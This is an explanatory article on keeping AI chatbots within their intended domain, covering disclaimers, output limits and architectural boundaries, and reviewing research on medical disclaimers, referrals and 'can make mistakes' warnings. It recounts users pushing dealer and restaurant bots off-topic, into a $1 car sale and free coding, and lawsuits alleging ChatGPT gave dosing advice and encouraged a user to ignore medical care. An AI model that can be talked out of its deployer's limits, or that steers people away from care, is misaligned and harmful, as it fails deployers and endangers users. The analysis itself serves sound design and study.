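# Keeping AI tools within their intended domain: disclaimers, output limits and architectural boundaries

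## What it means to limit an AI tool to its intended domain

Companies sell many AI tools for one job but build them on models that can do thousands of others. Limiting such a tool to its intended domain means getting it to do only that job. For example, in December 2023 the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, had a chat window supplied by the software firm Fullpath and labelled "powered by ChatGPT". Chris White, a software engineer who was looking at cars on the site, wondered how general the bot was and asked it to write a script in the programming language Python, which it did. He posted screenshots and other people joined in, as Business Insider reported in *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). One of them got the bot to agree to sell a car for $1, and Fullpath shut it down on that dealer's site.

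White hadn't broken anything. Fullpath had reportedly taken OpenAI's general chatbot, tuned it for car sales and linked it to the dealers' own systems, according to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*. The chatbot ran on a language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The dealer needs that generality because a customer may describe a rattling noise with three spelling mistakes in the middle of a complaint about the last repair, and a bot that only matches keywords won't understand it. But the same model that can understand the complaint can also write Python. Safety training doesn't separate these abilities, because a Python script is harmless. Models that refuse toxic or dangerous requests still tend to answer anything else, relevant or not, as Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing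 the Scope of Language Models*.

The *intended domain* of a tool is the set of tasks, topics or conditions for which its provider built it and is willing to take responsibility for it. A request outside that domain is an *out-of-domain request*, whether or not it could cause harm. The EU's AI Act uses a similar legal term, "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in its instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. A provider that advertises a shopping bot as able to answer any question may therefore have trouble arguing that it was intended only for shopping.

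Yunis and colleagues call the task "scoping" and define it formally. They split the set Q of all possible requests into D_rel, the relevant ones, and D_irr, everything else. A scoped model is a function f that gives an ordinary answer f(q) if the request q is in D_rel, and a rejection, f(q) = ⊥, if q is in D_irr. The answers to relevant requests must also stay as good as before, a condition that wouldn't apply to a program that only sorted requests. A car dealer's chatbot that refuses all requests for poetry but has become worse at explaining warning lights doesn't meet this condition.

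This definition assumes that somebody has drawn the line between D_rel and D_irr. Often the deployer (the business that offers the tool to the public) writes a sentence or two and leaves the model to infer the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a bot whose only instruction is to provide recipes and culinary advice for a recipe app. If a user asks for sports news, OpenAI wants the model to decline because the request goes against the spirit of the instruction, even though the instruction doesn't mention sport. By contrast, under the constitution Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the model should generally help when the deployer's instructions neither cover nor exclude a request. Its example is a general coding question sent to a customer-service bot for a software product.

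The two examples differ less than they seem to, because both AI companies ask the model to work out what the deployer would want. A software firm probably does want its customers to get help with code, while a recipe app gains little from providing football scores. But when the instructions give no clue, the model still has to default to either helping or declining, and a default of helping can lead a car dealer's chatbot to write Python for customers.

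Providers have three kinds of limit available, and many products combine them.

A *disclaimer* is a statement to the user about what the tool cannot do or what people should not use it for. It does not change the tool's output. Fullpath's chatbot offered a car for $1 despite having what the company's chief executive called "big disclaimers" (Horwitz, 2023, *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*).

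An *output limit* is a rule or mechanism that blocks, refuses or reshapes some outputs the system could otherwise produce. About a day after the screenshots spread, The Autopian tried Fullpath's bots at other dealers and found that they refused every question unrelated to cars, though the underlying model could presumably still write Python.

An *architectural boundary* is a limit built into a system's design, so that the system lacks the knowledge, the output channel or the permission to leave its domain. For example, a booking bot that can return only one of the free appointments in a workshop's calendar cannot return a script, whatever the user types.

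One way to classify a borderline case is to ask whether any input could produce the forbidden output while the limit is in place. With an output limit, some input usually could, or at least nobody can rule it out, whereas the designer of an architectural boundary can argue from the system's construction that none could.

### The path of a request

Suppose White's request for a script goes through a version of the dealer's system that has disclaimers, output limits and architectural boundaries. He types the request into a text box in the interface. Disclaimers belong in the interface, beside the box or under the answer. The interface can also set an architectural boundary by offering four buttons instead of a text box, so that nobody can submit a request for Python.

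The deployer's software places its own instructions, called the *system prompt*, before the user's words. A system prompt might tell the model that it helps a car dealer's customers, for instance. OpenAI calls this text a "developer" message and reserves "system" for messages that OpenAI itself adds. Every message carries a label for its source, and OpenAI trains its models to prioritize its own messages over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* extends that priority to the spirit of the higher-priority instructions as well as the letter.

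The application sets these labels, so a user can't become the developer by typing "I am the developer". Whether the model gives the labels their proper weight depends on its training. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues explain in an essay on scoping that training does not guarantee this, because the instructions and the request enter the same computation, and any fragment of the text can carry enough weight to override what came earlier. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. A system prompt is therefore an output limit, and how often it fails has to be measured for each model.

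Next, software cuts the whole text into *tokens*, units such as a word or a piece of a word. The model uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to turn this sequence into a probability for each token that could come next. A provider can change the model's behaviour by *fine-tuning* it, which means adjusting the weights through further training on a smaller set of examples. If the examples pair off-topic requests with refusals, the model becomes likely to refuse such requests. This too is an output limit, because the model may well still contain the knowledge needed to write Python. To create an architectural boundary at this stage, the provider would have to train a model that never learned Python.

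Access to the weights also lets developers screen requests using the model's internal state. Yunis and colleagues describe a probe, a small classifier that reads this state after the model takes in a request. The model writes an answer only if the probe accepts the request.

A program then builds the answer one token at a time. It picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Every answer has to pass through this step, so it is a good place for an architectural boundary. If the program may pick only tokens that continue an entry on an approved list, any answer not on the list has probability zero, however strongly the weights favour Python.

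Permissions work similarly. Models act on the outside world by calling other programs, such as a browser or a payment system, and the deployer decides which ones to connect. A bot with no connection to the sales system can write that it has sold a car for $1, but it cannot enter the sale.

An answer may have to pass a *guard classifier* before it reaches the screen. This is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those that aren't allowed. If it detects computer code, White sees a stock refusal instead of the script. Some deployers also put such a classifier in front of the model, to avoid paying for an answer that nobody will see. The classifier is an output limit in both positions. Once an answer has passed the filter, perhaps with a disclaimer underneath, the user is free to decide what to do with it.

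### Who is at the keyboard

A limit that works perfectly on one person may do nothing to another, so it matters which user a provider has in mind.

Most people never try to leave the domain. Horwitz told Business Insider that typical customers ask what to do about a brake light or want a service appointment. But such customers can leave the domain without noticing. Someone who has just described a collision to the dealer's bot might next ask whether a sore neck needs a doctor. The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" fits this case. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes it as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". Users who don't notice they have left the domain are also the most likely to get hurt, because they assume the provider stands behind the answer.

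Another kind of user knows or suspects there is a limit and makes a modest effort to get past it. White is a mild case, since he simply asked the least car-related question he could think of. If the bot had refused, a user like him might have reworded the question once or twice and then opened another chatbot. These are all *workarounds*, meaning anything a user does to get an output that a limit should have prevented, from ignoring a label to switching tools.

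Then there are people who attack a system persistently. Fullpath's logs showed some of them "at it for hours", Horwitz told Business Insider. In his own post Horwitz counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot say silly things and put the failures at 99%. That is a vendor's count in the week of an embarrassment, although Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the bot often refused. Even taking it at face value, about 30 attempts succeeded, and it only takes one to make a screenshot. (Horwitz also files the Python script under people gaming the bot, which is a generous description of asking it a question.)

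Persistent users can do much more than type requests into a chat. In March 2026 people noticed that Pepper, the ordering bot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would write Python in its chat. Two developers then built ways to use it from outside as a free coding assistant, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*. Chipotle soon changed its system to stop this.

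A disclaimer works only if users read it, believe it and act on it. Inattentive users won't read it, and others will read it and carry on. The threat of legal action helps, but perhaps not much. Chipotle's terms of use forbid altering the service except as reasonably necessary to use it for its "intended purpose", but a lawyer who spoke to Gizmodo likened the off-topic use to taking too many free samples at a cheese counter, and a law professor thought damages would be difficult to quantify. The professor thought the real legal risk was that one of the developers had published instructions and invited others to do the same with other companies' bots, which someone who only asks a bot for a script does not do.

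An output limit doesn't depend on the user's agreement, so it works very well for inattentive users. When they request something outside the tool's domain, the bot declines and they go elsewhere. However, the model or classifier must behave as trained when it receives inputs its trainers never saw. Stopping a persistent attacker also takes some luck, since the attacker can keep trying inputs until one works.

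An architectural boundary depends on the provider, who must accept a less capable product from the start and keep the boundary in place when customers ask for more. The boundary limits what the tool can output whatever the user's attitude, but it doesn't stop the user from opening another tool.

### Two errors, and why most refusals can be mistakes

A limit that sorts requests can fail by letting an out-of-domain answer through or by refusing a request that the provider built the tool to serve (a *false refusal*). Yunis and colleagues set the ideal at rejecting 0% of requests inside the domain and 100% of those outside it. A tool can easily reach the first figure by answering everything or the second by refusing everything, so either rate means little without the other.

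Delcourt and colleagues propose borrowing the information security practice of blocking by default and allowing only what the organisation's purpose requires. There is a good argument for this, because almost all possible requests to a car dealer's bot are out of domain. Yunis and colleagues note that scoping differs in this respect from ordinary safety refusals, where far fewer requests should be rejected than accepted. But people who open a car dealer's chat window mostly want to talk about cars, and errors occur on the requests they actually send.

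In a hypothetical but plausible case, a tool receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are out of domain. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly refuses 1% of in-domain requests.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of domain | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| In domain | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter stops 950 out-of-domain requests and refuses 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes, even though both of its error rates sound respectable. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would still leave that share at about 91%. Reducing the 1% of legitimate requests that the filter refuses matters much more. For even half of its refusals to be correct, it would have to refuse fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand.

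The share of refusals that are mistakes also depends on how many requests are out of domain. If a joke spreads online and 20% of requests become out of domain, the same filter makes 190,000 correct refusals and 8,000 false ones, so only 4% of its refusals are mistakes. On a test set with equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain requests, the share would be even lower, about 1%, making the filter look better than it does in use.

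Whether 9,990 false refusals are too many depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For the car dealer, a stray script wastes a little computing time and causes some embarrassment, while a false refusal may lose a service appointment. With more than ten false refusals for every request correctly stopped, this filter probably does more harm than good. If the stray answers were wrong doses of a medicine, it might be well worth using. Anthropic says explicitly that refusing has drawbacks ("unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'") and counts unnecessary warnings and disclaimers among the faults of an overcautious model.

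The same arithmetic applies to disclaimers and architectural boundaries. If every answer in the example carried a warning, 999 out of 1,000 warnings would appear under answers within the domain, and users would learn to ignore them. The booking bot that can return only free appointments will never write Python, but it also can't tell a customer whether it is safe to drive home with the brake light on.

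## Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers, 2022 to 2026

Most health warnings in general chatbots such as ChatGPT have been sentences that the model writes into its answer, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", often followed by medical advice. Unlike a fixed warning beside the chat window, which stays until the provider removes it, these sentences result from training and can become less common from one version to the next without an announced change of policy.

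Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured the decline in medical disclaimers in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, which npj Digital Medicine published that October as *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*. They collected 500 health questions commonly typed into search engines, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health, and test results. They added 1,500 images, 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and skin conditions, with plain questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?"

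Between February and April 2025, the researchers sent every question and image three times to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The preprint lists 17 models for the questions and 14 for the images. The results are labeled by the year each model was released, so the figure for 2022 describes how a model from 2022 answered in 2025. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise.

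By that measure, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of text answers from 2022 models, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. The decline is clear, but the yearly averages rest on very few models. The only 2022 model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 81% of its answers about mental health and an average of about 13% on the other four subjects. Mental health answers accounted for about three fifths of its disclaimers. The 2024 figure comes mostly from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the average weights that year's nine models equally, the other eight average just over 1%, so disclaimers had almost disappeared from those models a year earlier than the yearly averages suggest.

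Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second number doesn't fit their results for individual models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers with images, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them with only 3.1% of skin images and with no other images. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them with about 26% of skin images, 27% of mammograms and 69% of chest X-rays. A simple average of all these rates is about 10%. The decline at OpenAI is more convincing because it appears within a single product. GPT-4o's rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version.

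Disclaimers were more common in answers about images when the image showed something serious. GPT-4 Turbo included one in 52% of its answers about mammograms in the most suspicious category. Text answers did not follow this pattern. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety.

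### Advice to see a doctor

A second count seems to show the opposite. Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, drew 1,000 messages from a public collection of exchanges between patients and doctors on consultation websites. They kept the 227 in which someone described undiagnosed symptoms, had not yet seen a doctor in person and asked for advice. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of these as low urgency, 110 as intermediate and 40 as high. In July 2025 the team sent all 227 to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, and got 908 answers. The models told the user to consult a medical professional in 97% of the answers, including those that advised it only if the symptoms lasted or got worse.

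The two results are compatible because the teams counted different things. Sharma and colleagues excluded advice to see a doctor because it doesn't state the model's limits. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on one five-step scale and recorded only the highest step each answer reached.

| What the answer contains | Sharma and colleagues | Reis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No warning and no referral | No disclaimer | Step 1 |
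| "I am not a doctor" | Disclaimer | Step 2 |
| See a doctor if it gets worse | No disclaimer | Step 3 |
| See a doctor | No disclaimer | Step 4 |
| Get medical help immediately | No disclaimer | Step 5 |

Both studies tested Grok 3. Its answers contained no disclaimers in the first study, and 89% of them reached step 4 or 5 on referrals in the second. The referral figures for the other models were 89% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88% for GPT-4o and 74% for DeepSeek V3.

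All four models gave stronger advice for more urgent symptoms, and all but four of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages outright recommended seeing a professional. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, and its agreement with two doctors who checked a sample was only moderate to substantial. The doctors chose step 3 more often than GPT-4o did, so the share of outright referrals may be somewhat too high.

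Other counts vary so widely that I wouldn't be safe to quote any one percentage as the rate for chatbots in general.

In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o gave explicit disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a disclaimer in every text answer and in none of their answers about images, though each was asked only five image questions. The rate evidently depends heavily on the question, the set-up and what the researchers count as a disclaimer.

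### Which message helps a patient

For someone with chest pain, "go to an emergency department" is more useful than "I am an AI" because it tells them what to do. A disclaimer only warns them to discount the answer, without indicating by how much. Disclaimers would help more if they appeared mainly on worse answers. But *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a test on eye emergencies, found almost no correlation between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and how often its answers were potentially harmful.

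Referrals have weaknesses too. GPT-4o, Claude and Grok referred most people with low-urgency symptoms to a doctor, and advice that appears under nearly every answer is easy to ignore. People who do follow it may take up appointments they don't need. A referral also doesn't change the rest of the answer, so a person can book an appointment and still take the suggested pills before seeing the doctor.

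A referral also has to convey the right urgency. GPT-4o reached step 5 in only 23 answers, two of them to low-urgency messages, so at least 19 of the 40 urgent messages got no urgent referral. Ramaswamy and colleagues found a similar problem in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. In more than half of the emergencies they tested, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Such an answer would still count as a referral on the scale Reis and colleagues used.

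The test format may explain part of that failure. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style prompts with messages written as a patient would write them, using five general models instead of ChatGPT Health. Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam-style prompts to 70.1% with the natural messages, but about 30% of answers were still wrong.

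A referral of the right urgency is probably a better message than a disclaimer, but this judgement is based mostly on the content of the two messages. Neither Sharma's team nor Reis's observed patients, and the evidence Reis and colleagues cite on whether disclaimers change behaviour is mixed.

### What people do with the advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) observed 1,298 UK adults responding to invented illnesses. Each participant read up to two of ten written scenarios, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted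 sites such as the National Health Service's.

The groups using chatbots were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and none did so in more than about 44% of cases. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, which they did in under 35% of cases; the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. But when the researchers gave the same models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time.

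Much of the loss happened in the conversations between users and models. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds to three quarters of chats, but users often left it out of their final answer. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

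Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, and those with a chatbot did not choose significantly more urgent care than those without. Any cautions the models gave were evidently not enough to correct this. But the trial didn't compare answers with and without disclaimers, and it used models from 2024. Today's models have far more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues doubt that this alone would fix the problem, since even the older models could give most of the answers.

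### How bad the errors are

A missing warning matters more when the answers are more dangerous. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to four chatbots and found 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model.

A larger benchmark, *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), grades the severity of errors. It uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The worst system's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 24.6% of cases if somebody had followed them directly.

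More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A disclaimer is poorly suited to these, because even a cautious reader who checks every drug the chatbot recommends can miss a test it never mentions. The figure may be somewhat high, because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. The questions also came from doctors with difficult cases, so the rate doesn't apply to a patient asking about a cough.

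In the same benchmark, a control that recommended doing nothing had more potential for harm than any of the language models, which is a reason not to make chatbots refuse medical questions altogether. For people who can't easily see a doctor, a refusal may be worse than an imperfect answer.

### Why the disclaimers declined

Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, because the companies don't publish how they train this behaviour. One explanation is that better models need fewer warnings. Models that read the images more accurately wrote fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64 across all images, and −0.70 for mammograms). But newer models are generally more accurate, so this correlation would appear even if disclaimers had declined for an unrelated reason. Accuracy also can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest and weakest model in the study, put disclaimers in only 0.3% of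 its answers on medication safety.

Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human interaction with AI at MIT, suggested to O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* that competing companies may be dropping disclaimers to win trust and increase use. This is plausible, although Google competes for the same users and its models kept many more of their disclaimers.

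Training for helpfulness has somewhat better support as an explanation. Anthropic openly treats unnecessary disclaimers as a fault, and the drop in GPT-4o's rate within six months looks more like a change in tuning than a large improvement in medical skill. Competition may well be the reason for such tuning, so the two explanations are compatible. Users' impatience could also influence tuning if the people who rate answers during training mark down stock phrases, but none of these studies measured it. Experienced users often avoid triggering disclaimers.

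Companies may also have replaced disclaimers with more specific referrals, which would be the most reassuring explanation. Nobody seems to have applied Reis and colleagues' scale to the models of 2022, so it is unclear whether referrals rose as disclaimers fell.

### Company policy and the law

The disclaimer "I am not a doctor" implies that medical advice lies outside the chatbot's intended domain. That position has become harder to maintain now that companies sell health products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health "to support, not replace, medical care" (quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint*, 2026). Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that its usage policy classes diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses, for which a qualified professional must review the AI's output. A hospital can follow that rule, but someone asking about a rash at midnight has no professional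 available to review the answer.

Even professional review has limits. In a trial within the NOHARM study, 101 doctors wrote better treatment plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources. But they often left out valuable recommendations the model had made, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

On January 6, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration relaxed its medical device requirements for software that supports clinical decisions (Goodman and Morgan, 2026, *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*). California has moved in the other direction with AB 489, which extends existing rules on unlicensed health professionals to those who develop or deploy AI, according to The National Law Review.

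Several plaintiffs now accuse OpenAI of what amounts to unlicensed medical practice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covered one suit in October, in which David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT violated California law. He says it helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor, and that he ended up in hospital with mental health problems. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a similar accusation in a California court by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

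The Winters suit, filed in July 2026, concerns disclaimers most directly. The plaintiff, a Florida man who nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, alleges that ChatGPT at first told him to see a physician. In later conversations, he alleges, it dropped that advice, offered specific drug regimens and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to seek care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*. *AI in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes the allegation that safety disclaimers "faded" with prolonged use. Sharma's and Reis's counts could not have detected such a change, because both teams sent the models only single questions.

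## Trials of the warning that a chatbot can make mistakes

The fixed warning beside a chat window stays in place when the model changes or the conversation gets long, whereas disclaimers inside the answers seem to become less common. ChatGPT's warning reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Researchers can easily test such a warning by showing it to some people, hiding it from others and keeping everything else the same.

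Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. The researchers had written every case to include signs of both diagnoses, so neither was clearly wrong. Students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that explained why the diagnosis they had not chosen was correct, and they could change their answer. One group saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback, and the other did not.

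Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. Kıyak and colleagues think the warning made no difference because the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight. They call this a "behavioural floor", below which further reasons for caution have little effect. As evidence they cite the students' *weight of advice*, which measures how far people move from their own first answer towards an adviser's, from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The students averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking experiments.

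That comparison is shaky because weight of advice suits numerical estimates, where a person can move part of the way towards the advice. A student choosing between two diagnoses can only stay or switch, so the 0.15 is just the share of switches. There was also room for the warning to reduce that share. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the data are compatible with a warning that cuts the share of switches from 15% to roughly 8%, and also with one that doubles it. "Fail" is a strong word for such an uncertain result. The warning may have made some students think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. That difference was just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.059).

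Other people with medical training have been easier to mislead. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, in which misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped. But if doctors can still be misled after 20 hours of teaching, a one-line warning is unlikely to protect them.

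### Measuring appropriate reliance

Both diagnoses in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues were defensible, so the trial cannot show whether the students were right to ignore ChatGPT. This matters because a warning that made people ignore all advice would prevent every error the tool could cause but also make it useless. The better goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the tool's advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse.

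Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure this by having people answer a question alone, read a language model's advice and answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer differs from the advice, because otherwise there is nothing to decide. From these they calculate two rates. Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of good advice that people follow, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of bad advice that they reject. The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) divides the rate at which people follow good advice by the rate at which they follow bad advice:

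ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often, so they might as well toss a coin.

Suppose drivers ask a chatbot why their car is making a noise, and in 100 cases it disagrees with their first guess. The chatbot is right in 50 of these cases and wrong in the other 50.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | RLR | RSR | ARR | Right decisions |
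|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Warning that lowers all reliance | 24 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 58 |
| Warning that helps drivers spot errors | 30 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 65 |

The warning that lowers all reliance prevents four mistakes but also makes drivers reject six pieces of good advice, so they end up slightly worse off. It would still look successful in a study that counted only mistakes. The ratio stays at 1.5 because drivers are no better at telling good advice from bad.

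The ratio can also be misleading. If drivers followed only five pieces of good advice and one piece of bad advice, it would rise to 5, even though they would make only 54 right decisions. It has to be read alongside the two rates used to calculate it.

Bo, Wan and Anderson recruited 400 people online. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. The advice came from GPT-4o. On the logic questions, the researchers gave correct and incorrect advice equally often, and for the jars they mixed good estimates with ones that were too high or too low. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

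A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer at the end, reminding them to verify the information because the model might lack their full context. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability, in red below about 37% and in pink from there to about 61%. The last group got an *implicit answer*: the model's text supported one option without naming it, or the researchers removed the final calculation from its estimate of the jar, so that people had to work out the recommendation themselves.

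On the logic questions the results were as follows. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice.

| | Good advice followed (RLR) | Bad advice rejected (RSR) | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62* |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62* | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 0.58 | 0.63* | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers led people to reject more bad advice. Both groups also followed less of the good advice, though this drop was not significant by itself. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and the group that saw it followed slightly more good advice than the control group.

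In the jar task, none of the interventions significantly improved the ratio. People can move part of the way towards an estimate, so the researchers repeated the analysis with three definitions of following the advice, from any movement towards it to almost complete adoption. Under the loosest definition, people who had to do the last calculation themselves rejected 43% of the bad advice, compared with 15% in the control group. But they also followed less of the good advice, 67% compared with 91%. Some of them probably didn't think the calculation was worth doing. This group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, in relative terms.

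The disclaimer's success on the logic questions deserves some caution because it rests on two questions and was the only significant improvement (p = 0.04) among 12 comparisons of the ratio. If nothing worked, 12 independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 46% of the time. These tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it is not negligible. The better ratio also did not lead to significantly more correct final answers. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it.

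People were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer helped somewhat, since among people who saw it, those who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice.

The disclaimer, the crudest of the three changes, did best. Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit, while the other two took more effort than people wanted to make. With highlighting, a low probability for a word may only mean that the model could have used a synonym, so a true sentence can contain red words. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did.

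Disclaimers are probably less effective in everyday use than in this experiment. Participants saw four pieces of advice in about ten minutes and had to commit to their own answer before seeing each one, which in itself encourages people to think. Someone who uses a chatbot every day sees the same disclaimer thousands of times and often hasn't settled on an answer before reading the chatbot's. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect the effect to wear off and think disclaimers may suit new or occasional users best.

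### Warnings in the wording of the answer

If repetition is the problem, a warning that varies with the conversation might stay effective for longer. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried such a warning in a database course at a Canadian university, where 199 students completed an assignment with a GPT-4 tutor available. The students first answered a question about locking protocols on their own and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some of them, the system prompt instructed the model to end every reply with a reminder of its limitations, in its own words.

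The tutor was bad at this question, and its help lowered the students' scores. On average, students lost 0.05 of a possible 1 mark with the disclaimer and 0.14 without it. The researchers conclude that the disclaimer made students less susceptible to wrong advice, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimer also changed fewer answers, 1.04 on average compared with 1.26, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The strongest evidence was for a difference in message length, as students who saw the disclaimer wrote an average of 26 words per message to the tutor instead of 22. They may have been explaining more of their own reasoning, which would be a good sign, but we can't confirm this from word counts alone.

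The same experiment tested something close to a statement of the tutor's intended domain. Before opening the chat, some students read a summary of its goals and restrictions, which said that it would not give direct solutions or discuss unrelated topics. Others read the whole system prompt, and a control group read an unrelated text. Neither disclosure made students less likely to lose marks to bad advice. Slightly more students in both of these groups than in the control group opened with an off-topic message or an attempt to get round the rules, evidently because reading about the limits gave some of them the idea of testing them. One student who had read the full prompt reported taking the tutor "completely off topic" and getting it to write code.

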